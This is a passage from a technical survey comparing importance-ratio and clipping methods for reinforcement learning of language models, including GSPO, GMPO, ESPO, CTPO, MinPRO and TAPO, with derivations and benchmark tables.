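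TRM distinguishes the two cases by comparing full next-token distributions. The KL divergence is at least 2.3 in the first case but can be as low as 0.001 in the second. M2PO handles staleness well but would not filter out the mismatch error.

### Different corrections for different causes

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) tested the two causes separately in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 40 steps on Countdown, a game where the player uses arithmetic to reach a target number. One set of runs used generation software with 8-bit numbers, and another used a generator that kept its initial weights throughout.

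One experiment compared token ratios, capped at 2, with a newer correction, score centering. The average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over possible next tokens is zero on-policy but not off-policy, so off-policy, even an advantage that is the same for every token pushes the model in some direction. Score centering subtracts this average at each position. On-policy training raised the model's accuracy from 8.2% to 46.5%.

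| Correction | 8-bit generator | Old generator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped token ratios | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Engine mismatch stayed about the same size during training, so removing its main bias was enough. Staleness compounded because any error left after the correction entered the next update and helped move the policy further from the old data. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, token ratios stopped working at step 11, when their effective sample size fell below half the number of samples. Refreshing the generator at that point prevented later collapses. The models were small, the runs were short and the accuracy test had only 64 problems, so the ranking may change at larger scale.

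Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Score Centering*, address the changes that remain after both corrections, in the text before a token and in how the model continues after it. Full sequence ratios produced extreme gradients in their experiments, so they instead penalize the KL divergence between the current and rollout policies at each token, and reset the comparison whenever the generator receives new weights. Combined with capped token ratios, the method gave the best final scores on all six tasks that required a model to act over many steps, including tool use, games and software engineering. On one of these tasks, AppWorld, it scored 14.3% higher than score centering without the penalty.

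## One ratio for the whole response: GSPO and its argument

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) gives every token of a response the same ratio and clips whole responses instead of single tokens. Zheng and colleagues of the Qwen team introduced it in July 2025, five months before their MiniRL experiments. They had seen GRPO runs collapse and could not recover them by returning to an earlier checkpoint and retuning the settings. They attributed the collapses to GRPO's use of a separate ratio for each token.

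### The objective and its gradient

GSPO keeps GRPO's group-based advantage $\hat A_i$. Its ratio is the length-normalised sequence ratio, which is the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s_i(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}=\exp\Big(\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log r_{i,t}\Big).$$

A response with token ratios 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2 has a full sequence ratio of 1.188, and the cube root of that is 1.059. The objective has PPO's form, with one term per response:

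$$J_{\text{GSPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_i\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(s_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big)\Big].$$

If $s_i$ passes the limit in the direction that the advantage favours, every token of the response loses its gradient. Leaving clipping aside, the gradients of the two methods are

$$\nabla J_{\text{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_i\hat A_i\,\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_t r_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})\Big],$$

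$$\nabla J_{\text{GSPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_i\hat A_i\,\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_t s_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})\Big].$$

GRPO and GSPO differ only in the weight on each token. In the example, GRPO uses 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2, while GSPO uses 1.059 for all three tokens. At the first update on a new batch, all of these weights are 1, so the gradients are identical. With four updates per batch, the two methods can therefore differ only in the last three. With one update per batch and no engine mismatch in the ratio, they are the same algorithm.

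GSPO also keeps the factor $1/|y_i|$, which here comes from differentiating the root. Like GRPO, it therefore penalizes each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is long.

### The matching-units argument

Zheng and colleagues argue that the unit of the optimisation objective should match the unit of reward, which is the whole response. They also argue that a token ratio cannot correct a difference between two distributions, because importance sampling relies on averaging many samples and a token ratio uses only one from each next-token distribution. They conclude that both the correction and the clipping should apply to whole responses.

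GSPO starts from the fact that an outcome reward scores the whole response, which is true by definition. Its principle that the unit of optimization should match the unit of reward is harder to defend. On-policy, the gradient of the whole-response objective is exactly a sum over tokens, and giving every token equal credit produces the right update on average, so the units do not have to match. Off-policy, the principle has some support, because the exact weight for an outcome reward is the full sequence ratio, which covers every token of the response. But GSPO takes the $|y|$-th root of that ratio, so its single weight per response is no longer the exact off-policy correction.

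The point about single samples does not distinguish GSPO from GRPO. Importance sampling is correct on average even with one sample, and more samples only reduce the noise. If the old policy picks A or B at even odds and the current one picks A with probability 0.7, the weights are 1.4 for A and 0.6 for B, and a single weighted draw has the right expected value. A response is also a single draw, from a much larger distribution. GSPO averages its weights over the responses in a batch, and GRPO averages over their tokens.

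The one real difference is that GSPO draws a whole group of responses from the same prompt, while the same long partial solution almost never occurs twice, so GRPO has only one sampled next token after it. However, the token-level objective is an average over partial solutions, so one token from each of a million partial solutions is a fair sample, just as one answer from each person is enough for a survey.

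### What the geometric mean leaves out

In the two-choice example, weighting by the full sequence ratio recovered the current policy's expected reward of 0.74 from old responses. The two rewarded responses have full ratios of 2.24 and 0.72. GSPO uses their square roots, 1.50 and 0.85, which gives

$$(1.50+0.85)/4=0.59.$$

Part of the shortfall arises because the four square roots average 0.95 instead of 1. Rescaling them to average 1 raises the estimate to 0.62, which is still only halfway from the old policy's 0.50 to the correct 0.74.

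The exponent explains the halfway result. Among responses of $T$ tokens, weighting old samples by $s$ and rescaling gives samples from a distribution proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)^{1-1/T}\;\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/T}.$$

With two tokens, this is an even blend of the two policies. With 10,000 tokens, the current policy has an exponent of 0.0001, so the blend is almost entirely the old policy. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, describe this as a length-dependent bias, and Zhang and colleagues also class the normalised ratio as biased.

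*ReSPO* (2026) compares responses of different lengths. Suppose one response has 1,000 tokens, another has 10,000, and both have an average log-ratio of 0.001. Their full sequence ratios are 2.7 and about 22,000, but GSPO gives both a weight of 1.001.

The gradient matters more for training than the estimated reward, and GSPO does fairly well on the gradient when responses are short. The next table returns to the two-choice example, with a baseline of 0.5 and GSPO's slopes doubled to undo the division by length.

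| Probability | True slope | Token ratio | Length-normalised ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.2 | 0 | 0.07 |
| A after A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| B after B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.39 |

GSPO recognises A as the better opening, which the token ratio misses, although it understates the benefit. This advantage shrinks as responses get longer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization*, expand the geometric mean for small changes. Writing $r_t=1+d_t$ as before and multiplying by $T$, their result becomes

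$$T(s-1)=\sum_t d_t+\frac1T\sum_{i<j}d_id_j-\frac12\Big(1-\frac1T\Big)\sum_t d_t^2+\cdots$$

The full sequence ratio contains the sum of the products $d_id_j$, which the token-level objective omits. GSPO keeps $1/T$ of this sum, which is half for two tokens and 1/4,096 for 4,096 tokens. It also adds a term in $d_t^2$ that is absent from the full ratio. For long reasoning responses, GSPO therefore omits the interactions between steps almost as completely as GRPO does, even though its ratio covers the whole response.

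Shen and colleagues also tested length normalisation within their own method, which applies a smooth weight to the full sequence ratio and reduces that weight when the ratio is far from 1. Their mixture-of-experts model trained stably without normalisation. Its gradients spiked periodically when they normalised by $\sqrt T$, and it collapsed around step 350 when they normalised by $T$. They attribute this instability to long responses dominating the gradient. The result may not carry over to GSPO, because GSPO divides each response's gradient by its length and their method does not.

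### Lower variance and tolerance of outliers

The best defence of GSPO is that $s$ is stable, even if it is not an importance weight. Zheng and colleagues say that they normalise by length to reduce variance, and that otherwise a change in a few tokens could make the ratio fluctuate dramatically.

*Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) states this as a bound. If every token's log-ratio lies between $-L$ and $L$, then $s$ lies between $e^{-L}$ and $e^{L}$ for a response of any length, while the full sequence ratio can range from $e^{-LT}$ to $e^{LT}$. With $L=0.01$ and 10,000 tokens, $s$ stays between 0.99 and 1.01, but the full ratio could reach $e^{100}$. The narrow range is not evidence that the correction is accurate, since a constant weight of 1 satisfies the same bound without correcting anything.

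*Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) defends the geometric mean by arguing that its bias is bounded and worth accepting for lower variance. The bound depends on the average log-ratio and the number of tokens, so the defence is strongest for short segments. With an average log-ratio of 0.001, a 50-token reasoning step has an exact ratio of 1.051 and a geometric mean of 1.001, a modest error. For a 10,000-token response with the same average log-ratio, the exact ratio is about 22,000, while the geometric mean is still 1.001.

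Liu (2025), in *Rethinking GSPO*, measured how much averaging token log-ratios over a response reduces their variance. The experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with responses that averaged 817 tokens. If the log-ratios were independent, their mean over a response of that length would have 1/817 of the variance of a single one. Liu reports a variance 3.6 times higher than this prediction and attributes most of the gap to a slight correlation between tokens. The two average variances in the paper, 0.0000068 for responses and 0.00081 for tokens, imply that it is 6.8 times higher. By either figure, averaging reduces the variance by a factor of more than 100.

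The same measurement casts doubt on the idea that ordinary token ratios add much noise to the gradient. A variance of 0.00081 means a typical token weight differs from 1 by about 3%, which raises the average squared weight by less than 0.1%. Giving every token equal credit already produces far more noise. If token ratios destabilise training through noise, rare extreme values are the more likely cause, and Liu's dense model probably produced fewer of them than a mixture-of-experts model would.

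GSPO handles extreme token ratios well. Suppose the token discussed earlier, with a ratio of 900 and a negative advantage, is in a response of 10,000 tokens whose other ratios are all 1. GRPO multiplies that token's gradient by 900, whereas GSPO multiplies every token's gradient by 1.0007.

GSPO tolerates changes in expert routing because it divides the log-probability of the response by its length. Zheng and colleagues instead argue that a mixture-of-experts model remains a competent language model when its experts change, so the probability of the whole response will not fluctuate drastically. But if new routing shifts the log-probability of 1,000 tokens in a 10,000-token response by 0.1 each, in random directions, the total typically shifts by about 3.2, which changes the probability of the response by a factor of about 24. The geometric mean of the token probabilities changes by only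 about 0.03%.

### What GSPO's clipping measures

Liu's figures imply that $s$ typically differs from 1 by about 0.3%, so multiplying the gradient by $s$ hardly changes it. For the responses it keeps, GSPO is therefore almost the plain policy gradient with GRPO's length averaging and no off-policy correction. GSPO's main effect comes from which responses it drops.

The ratio has a clear meaning for that decision. At each position, the expected value of $\log r_t$ under the rollout policy is minus the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. Over a long response these terms average out, so

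$$\log s\approx-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

GSPO's lower limit therefore caps the average distance between the policies along a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V3.2's mask applies the same test, because the average it compares with a threshold is $-\log s$. DeepSeek combined the test with token ratios, which shows that response-level clipping does not require GSPO's weight.

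Zheng and colleagues also justify length normalisation by saying that otherwise responses of different lengths would need different clipping ranges. Normalising does not entirely remove this problem. Their experiments allowed $s$ to fall to 0.9997 or rise to 1.0004, which corresponds to very different ranges for the full sequence ratio:

| Response length | Lower limit on the full ratio | Upper limit on the full ratio |
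|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.74 | 1.49 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.05 | 55 |

If token log-ratios are roughly independent, random variation in their sum grows with $\sqrt T$, while the permitted range grows with $T$. Short responses will therefore exceed the limit by chance more often than long ones. If the range on the full ratio were fixed instead, long responses would exceed it more often.

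The narrow range also matters for engine mismatch. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GSPO could use probabilities directly from the generation software, so the training software would not have to recompute them. They present this as a likely benefit but report no experiment. GSPO should tolerate a few large errors of either sign, but a small difference at every token is more of a problem. If the two kinds of software differ by an average KL divergence of 0.0005, long responses start with $s$ near 0.9995, already below the limit of 0.9997. GSPO would then discard most long wrong answers before the first update, unless the developers widened the range.

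### The Qwen3 experiments

Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO on a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. They made four updates per batch and tested the model on AIME 2024 and two programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and CodeForces. For GRPO, they clipped ratios at 0.2 below 1 and 0.27 above it, a range they had tuned carefully. For GSPO, they clipped at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it.

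GSPO trained stably and reached higher training accuracy and benchmark scores than GRPO with the same compute and number of prompts. Qwen says it used GSPO to train the Instruct, Coder and Thinking versions of Qwen3, so the method works at production scale.

In the mixture-of-experts experiments, about 10% of the experts that the model activated for the same response changed after each update. GRPO needed Routing Replay to train properly despite these changes. GSPO trained without it, which saved memory and communication and avoided restricting which experts the model could use.

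GSPO also clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, and adjusting the clipping ranges did not change this order of magnitude. Zheng and colleagues infer that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy and use the data inefficiently, since GSPO learned faster from fewer tokens. Another explanation is that the clipping itself helped GSPO. It removes the responses whose probability has moved furthest in the intended direction, so the remaining responses are closer to on-policy data. GRPO might improve in the same way with a similar response-level filter.

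The comparison cannot separate these explanations, because the two runs differed in the weight, the unit of clipping, the width of the clipping range and the use of Routing Replay. It is good evidence for GSPO as a complete recipe but much weaker evidence for the matching-units argument, which concerns the weight.

### GSPO-token

Zheng and colleagues also define a variant, GSPO-token, for cases where different tokens should receive different advantages, such as conversations with several turns. It replaces $s_i$ with

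$$s_{i,t}=\bar s_i\,\frac{p_{i,t}}{\bar p_{i,t}},$$

where $p_{i,t}$ is the current policy's probability of token $t$, and a bar tells the software to treat a quantity as a constant when it differentiates. The fraction always equals 1, so $s_{i,t}$ has the same value as $s_i$, but its gradient passes through token $t$ alone. The contribution of a response becomes

$$s_i\,\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_t\hat A_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t}).$$

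If all tokens have the same advantage, the objective, clipping and gradient are identical to those of GSPO. If the advantages differ, clipping applies to each token separately. When $s_i$ exceeds the upper limit, clipping removes the gradients of tokens with positive advantages but not those of tokens with negative advantages.

GSPO-token assigns credit per token but applies the correction per sequence, which does not fit well with the principle that the two units should match. It also lacks a clear derivation. For a true token-level advantage under the current policy, the exact weight is the prefix ratio, but $s_i$ also includes later tokens. Zheng and colleagues did not test it with advantages that differ between tokens in a response. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same geometric mean in a loss that weights all tokens in the batch equally, and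 reports an average gain of 2% over GRPO.

### GMPO: the same mean with token-level clipping

Zhao and colleagues' geometric-mean policy optimization (GMPO) uses the same weight as GSPO when neither method clips. GMPO clips each token's ratio to between $e^{-0.4}$ and $e^{0.4}$ (0.67 to 1.49) before taking the geometric mean. A token whose ratio passes its limit contributes no gradient, but the rest of the response still trains.

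GMPO beat GRPO on several kinds of task. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 63.4% on five mathematics benchmarks with GMPO and 59.3% with GRPO, using eight updates per batch and responses of up to 3,000 tokens. The gains were smaller for two Qwen2.5-Math models, at 1.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter version and 1.4 for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. On ALFWorld, a simulation of multi-step household tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 85.9% with GMPO and 72.8% with GRPO. On Countdown, a very small mixture-of-experts model collapsed after about 250 steps of GRPO but trained stably with GMPO.

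An ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B changed the mean and the clipping separately:

| Objective | Average score |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, token clipping (GRPO) | 51.2% |
| Geometric mean, no clipping | 52.3% |
| Geometric mean, clipping the full sequence ratio | 52.6% |
| Geometric mean, token clipping (GMPO) | 52.7% |
| Product without the root, token clipping | 52.0% |

The third variant is close to GSPO. It limits the full sequence ratio to between 0.67 and 1.49, roughly what GSPO's clipping range allows for a 1,000-token response. It scored almost the same as GMPO, but Zhao and colleagues prefer token clipping because token ratios varied less during training. One AIME problem changes the five-benchmark average by 0.67 points, so the four alternatives to GRPO are practically tied. The unit of clipping made no measurable difference to accuracy here, and even GRPO's deficit of 1.5 points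 is small.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that, for small policy changes, the geometric and arithmetic objectives differ only at second order. For one response, the difference is

$$J_{\text{GMPO}}-J_{\text{GRPO}}\approx-\frac{\hat A}{2}\operatorname{Var}(d_t),$$

where the variance is over the tokens of the response. With Liu's token variance, the difference is about 0.0004 times the advantage. For a correct response, the geometric mean slightly favours changes that are even across tokens. For a wrong one, the sign reverses and it favours uneven changes. The reason is visible in the gradient. When a bad token's probability has already halved, GRPO without clipping would halve that token's weight, but the geometric mean continues to push it down at nearly full strength.

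### The perplexity reading

Liu proposes a theoretical basis for the root. The perplexity of a response is the inverse of the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and it is a standard measure of how well a language model predicts a text. It follows that

$$s=\frac{\text{perplexity under }\pi_{\text{old}}}{\text{perplexity under }\pi_\theta}.$$

The earlier response with token probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a perplexity of 1.41. If an update raises the response's total probability by a factor of 1.188, its perplexity falls to 1.33, and the ratio of the old perplexity to the new one is again 1.059. The logarithm of $s$ is the change in average log-probability per token, so GSPO's clipping range allows that average to change by between $-0.0003$ and $+0.0004$.

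This is an identity, and Liu confirmed it numerically to within an average error of 0.05%. The identity makes $s$ easier to interpret but does not make $s$ a correction for off-policy data. Liu acknowledges that the standard importance weight is the full ratio, "requiring no modification or normalization", but calls that ratio impractical.

Liu also claims that GSPO optimises perplexity, citing a fall in perplexity from 4.59 to 1.14 during training. But GSPO lowers the perplexity of correct responses and raises that of wrong ones, and the final value mostly shows that the model had become very confident in its own answers. Other methods that reinforce successful responses can have the same effect. Liu attributes the run's stability to the geometric mean, on the grounds that GSPO clipped only 9.5% of responses despite the narrow clipping range. There was no comparable GRPO run, so it is unclear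 whether token ratios would have been less stable.

### ESPO: grouping tokens by uncertainty

Clipping a whole response can discard useful parts of it. *ESPO* (Sheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this "gradient underutilization". *HISPO* (2026) similarly criticizes GSPO for not distinguishing between segments of a reasoning trace.

ESPO groups the tokens of a response by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about the next token, so tokens in a group need not be adjacent. Each group gets its own geometric mean ratio and its own clipping range. The range is wider for groups with higher average entropy, to let uncertain choices change more than confident ones. It equals 0.02 times the group's average entropy divided by the highest possible entropy for the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a group with an average entropy of 1 gets a range of about 0.0017, and one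 with an average of 0.1 gets about 0.00017.

Sheng and colleagues trained four Qwen3 base models for 200 steps and averaged their scores on four sets of mathematics problems. CISPO, which caps token weights without removing gradients, was the strongest alternative.

| Model | GSPO | CISPO | ESPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 20.9% | 23.0% | 23.6% |
| 4B | 33.0% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| 14B | 41.4% | 44.7% | 44.8% |
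| 30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 33.4% | 41.1% | 42.5% |

ESPO's large lead over GSPO on the 30-billion-parameter model depended on both its components. ESPO's score fell to 35.3% with GSPO's fixed clipping range and to 32.4% without grouping. But CISPO, which uses neither component, came within 1.4 points of the full version of ESPO. ESPO's score also dropped to 40.4% when the researchers halved the multiplier on its clipping range, and to 41.0% when they raised the multiplier to 0.05. The results support the complaint that GSPO discards too much, at least in short runs. They are weaker evidence that entropy defines the right groups, since a method with no groups did nearly as well.

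ESPO changes the importance correction and the clipping but not how credit is assigned. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, because the formula contains only that response's reward and statistics over other responses, although Sheng and colleagues describe the advantages as token-wise. The ratio for each group of tokens is also not an exact importance weight, because it takes a root, as GSPO's ratio does, and leaves out the tokens that lie between members of the group.

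### The return to a token-level objective

In July 2025, Zheng and colleagues called GRPO's objective "ill-posed". In December, the same team built MiniRL on token ratios and justified them by the first-order expansion. By this argument, the ratio can be per token even though the reward is for the whole response, as long as the policy being trained stays close to the one that generated the responses.

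MiniRL also went back to clipping individual tokens. According to a footnote, token clipping "has worked decently", and response-level clipping is an alternative to be compared in later work. MiniRL uses Routing Replay again for off-policy training.

In the later work, dividing by response length lowered MiniRL's scores, and GSPO's gradient contains the same division. MiniRL also collapsed when the team removed the token weights that corrected for engine mismatch. A GSPO weight close to 1 would correct little of that mismatch, although GSPO's response-level clipping might prevent some of the damage.

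The December paper explains when token ratios are valid and traces their failures to stale data, mismatched software and unstable routing. This theory removes the main reason for GSPO's weight, $s$, although the paper neither retracts GSPO nor tests it. The case for response-level clipping still holds, because it never depended on $s$ being the right weight for the gradient.

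## Accounting for the tokens that came before: prefix ratios and budgets

GSPO keeps or discards whole responses, so it cannot train on the usable opening of a response that later drifts from the current policy. Several methods from 2026 instead decide at each token, based on the text up to that point. If the current policy would rarely write that text, the tokens after it are weak evidence about the policy's own responses and should count for less or not at all.

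MinPRO, CTPO and TAPO change the weight of each token. CPPO instead limits how much change can build up along the response. It extends DPPO, which measures the change at each token without accounting for the text before it. All five methods use a whole-response advantage in their main experiments.

| Method | Weight on token $t$ | When the token loses its gradient |
|---|---|---|
| MinPRO | $r_t\times\min(r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})$, capped at 5 | never |
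| CTPO | $\rho_{1:t}$, the prefix ratio | the prefix ratio leaves a range that widens along the response |
| TAPO | $(\rho_{1:t})^{1/t}$, the geometric mean so far | the mean leaves a range that narrows along the response |
| DPPO | $r_t$ | the next-token probabilities have changed too much |
| CPPO | $r_t$ | the probabilities have changed too much at this token or over the prefix |

Like PPO, the last four methods drop a token only when the update would push its ratio further in the direction it has already moved.

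### Three versions of the prefix weight

The prefix ratio is the exact weight for a token-level advantage under the current policy, but its variance becomes very large on long responses. CTPO uses the full product of token ratios and relies on clipping to control the variance. MinPRO (Lei et al.) replaces the product of the earlier ratios with the smallest of them. TAPO (Cai et al.) takes the $t$-th root of the full product.

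These weights respond to different kinds of drift. The table shows the weight on the 1,000th token of a response when that token's own ratio is 1.

| Change in the 999 earlier tokens | Exact prefix ratio | MinPRO | TAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token half as likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9993 |
| One token twice as likely | 2 | 1 | 1.0007 |
| One half as likely, another twice as likely | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Every token 0.1% less likely | 0.37 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

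MinPRO is exact when the only change is that one earlier token has become less likely. It doesn't capture gradual drift, and it almost never gives extra weight to a prefix that has become more likely, because a single ratio below 1 prevents this. The minimum also never rises as the response proceeds. If token ratios typically vary by 3%, the smallest of 1,000 is about 0.91 and the smallest of 10,000 about 0.89, so ordinary variation reduces the weight of late tokens by roughly a tenth. MinPRO therefore mainly reduces the weight of everything that follows a rare, large drop.

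When the prefix is long, any single token's ratio hardly changes TAPO's weight. This includes the current token's ratio, so TAPO loses most of the correction for that token, which GRPO keeps. At position 10,000, a token with a ratio of 1.5 gets a weight of 1.00004 if the other ratios are 1.

### Why one clipping range widens and the other narrows

Zhang and colleagues clip CTPO's prefix ratio to the range

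$$e^{-0.025\sqrt t}\le\rho_{1:t}\le e^{0.05\sqrt t}.$$

TAPO's range shrinks instead. For a response of $T$ tokens, the permitted distance from 1 is

$$\varepsilon_t=\varepsilon_{\min}+(\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min})\,\frac{1/\sqrt t-1/\sqrt T}{1-1/\sqrt T}.$$

It starts at 0.2, GRPO's usual value, and ends at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, which are GSPO's values.

The two rules agree because one applies to a sum and the other to a mean. The logarithm of the prefix ratio is a sum of $t$ token log-ratios. If these are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the spread of the sum is $\sigma\sqrt t$. TAPO divides the sum by $t$, which reduces the spread to $\sigma/\sqrt t$. With $\sigma=0.03$, the spread of the sum grows from 0.3 at 100 tokens to 3 at 10,000, while the spread of the mean falls from 0.003 to 0.0003. A limit that scales with the spread must therefore widen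 with $t$ for the sum and narrow for the mean.

Raising TAPO's limits to the power $t$ puts both methods on the same scale. For a response of 10,000 tokens, the permitted prefix ratios are:

| Position | CTPO | TAPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.975 to 1.05 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| 100 | 0.78 to 1.65 | 0.16 to 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 to 148 | 0.05 to 55 |

TAPO is much more permissive early in the response, but the two ranges are similar at the end.

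Both rules account for the spread of the log-ratios but not their average, which is slightly below zero. For small policy changes, the average is about $-\sigma^2/2$ per token, so the average of the sum falls in proportion to $t$ and eventually outgrows the spread. With a token variance of 0.0008, close to what Liu measured in a GSPO run, the sum averages $-4$ after 10,000 tokens. At that length, CTPO's lower limit is $-2.5$ and TAPO's is $-3$, so clipping would remove the gradient from the last tokens of a typical wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues observed clipping rates of about 5% to 10% at every position, which suggests that their policy drifted less than this. With a fixed clipping range, the rate rose from almost 0% for early tokens to as much as 20% for late ones.

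### MinPRO on old data

Lei and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, allowing responses of up to 20,480 tokens and making 16 updates per batch. They made the data older by delaying training on each batch. The table gives average accuracy in percent on seven mathematics benchmarks. The age of the data is the number of updates since the model generated it.

| Method | 8B, age 0–15 | 8B, age 32–47 | 8B, age 64–79 | 14B, age 32–47 |
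|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.8 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 51.6 |
| GSPO | 59.2 | 50.0 | 48.2 | 60.4 |
| CISPO | 58.7 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 61.7 |
| M2PO | 58.5 | 58.7 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| MinPRO | 59.3 | 59.4 | 58.3 | 62.6 |

The comparison with CISPO is the most informative, because MinPRO uses the same loss and cap and adds only one factor, the minimum of the earlier ratios. That factor raised the score by 0.6 points on nearly fresh data and by 0.9 to 2.6 points on old data. MinPRO still scored 57.2% when the data were 256 to 271 updates old. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, it kept a higher and steadier training reward than the other four methods. The scores come from the checkpoint with the best average on the same benchmarks, so MinPRO's lead of 0.5 to 1.4 points over M2PO on old data is less certain than its large lead over GRPO.

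Another experiment used data 64 to 79 updates old and varied only how the weight combines the token ratios. The baseline was CISPO, which ignores the prefix.

| Weight | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Token ratio times smallest earlier ratio (MinPRO) | 58.3% |
| Geometric mean of the prefix | 57.3% |
| Token ratio alone (CISPO) | 56.6% |
| Arithmetic mean of the prefix | 54.0% |
| Full prefix product | 52.7% |

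The prefix ratio, which is exact in theory, scored lowest, 3.9 points below ignoring the prefix. The cap of 5 may be part of the reason, since long products often reach it and prefixes that reach it all get the same ratio. The geometric mean is close to 1 for nearly every token, so it corrects very little, yet it scored slightly higher than the token ratio. On data this old, avoiding extreme weights mattered more than correcting for the change in policy.

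### CTPO with tool use

Zhang and colleagues tested CTPO on a task where the model can write Python code, run it and use the output in its reasoning. Each response had up to five such turns and 8,000 tokens, and training used about 40,000 mathematics problems. The average score over four competition benchmarks for Qwen3-4B was 43.2% with GRPO, 47.7% with GSPO and 51.4% with CTPO. For Qwen3-14B, the paper also reports CTPO with a fixed clipping range:

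| Benchmark | GRPO | GSPO | CTPO, fixed range | CTPO, widening range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 55.3% | 56.4% | 55.5% | 65.0% |
| AIME 2026 | 49.8% | 56.1% | 57.5% | 59.1% |
| BRUMO 2025 | 61.9% | 63.3% | 62.6% | 63.0% |
| HMMT 2025 | 51.5% | 46.0% | 47.1% | 48.0% |
| Average | 54.6% | 55.5% | 55.7% | 58.8% |

With a fixed clipping range, the prefix ratio beat GSPO by only 0.2 points. The widening range added 3.1 points, and three quarters of that came from AIME 2025, which has 30 problems. On the other three benchmarks, it added between 0.4 and 1.6 points. Zhang and colleagues kept the other training settings the same to isolate the importance ratio, but they also changed the clipping rule, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement over GSPO on the 14B model.

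### The proof behind CTPO and the algorithm

CTPO's proof of unbiasedness assumes a token-level advantage, so it does not cover the whole-response advantage used in the experiments. In the two-choice example, the whole-response advantage gave the first choice a slope of 0 instead of 0.2, and clipping adds further bias.

The published objective has a second problem. It does not mark the earlier ratios as constants, and differentiating the full product gives

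$$\nabla_\theta\big(\rho_{1:t}\hat A\big)=\rho_{1:t}\hat A\sum_{i=1}^{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}).$$

Token $i$ then receives a contribution from its own position and every later one. This would be correct with true token-level advantages, but with the whole-response advantage each contribution repeats the same credit. At the first update on a batch, when every ratio is 1, the first token of an 8,000-token response would count 8,000 times as much as the last. Treating the earlier ratios as constants avoids this and matches the form of the gradient in the proof. The MinPRO and TAPO objectives both specify this treatment.

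### TAPO and the table by granularity

Cai and colleagues derive the same exact ratio but then take its root, which loses the exactness that motivated the method. In the two-choice example, with a baseline of 0.5, TAPO's slopes for the three probabilities are 0, 0.70 and 0.39, compared with true values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3. TAPO's slopes are reasonable for two tokens, but the weight approaches 1 as the prefix grows.

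TAPO is easier to defend as a filter. Its lower limit applies GSPO's test of average drift at every position instead of once per response, so TAPO can train on the early part of a wrong answer and drop only the tokens that come after the average drift passes that limit.

The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B-Base separately on mathematics and programming, with eight updates per batch and responses of up to 20,000 tokens. Each average below covers four benchmarks. The comparisons include SAPO, which reduces the gradient gradually instead of using hard clipping, and DCPO, which adapts the clipping range. They also include RIPO, earlier work by some of the same researchers, which also keeps the token ratio and changes the clipping.

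| Method | Unit of the ratio | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | token | 27.7% | 52.4% |
| CISPO | token | 30.5% | 51.3% |
| DAPO | token | 34.6% | 54.3% |
| DCPO | token | 34.6% | 54.1% |
| SAPO | token | 35.0% | 53.5% |
| GSPO | response | 35.1% | 53.7% |
| GMPO | response | 35.1% | 54.4% |
| DPPO | token | 39.0% | 53.8% |
| RIPO | token | 40.5% | 57.2% |
| TAPO | prefix | 41.0% | 58.6% |

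TAPO's advertised gain of 48% on mathematics is relative to GRPO, the weakest method in that column. TAPO led RIPO by 0.5 points, and RIPO scored higher on two of the four mathematics benchmarks. Methods with a token ratio scored between 27.7% and 40.5%, so the unit of the ratio explains little of the variation. TAPO also led RIPO on smaller models, by 0.3 points at 1.7 billion parameters and 1.2 points at 4 billion.

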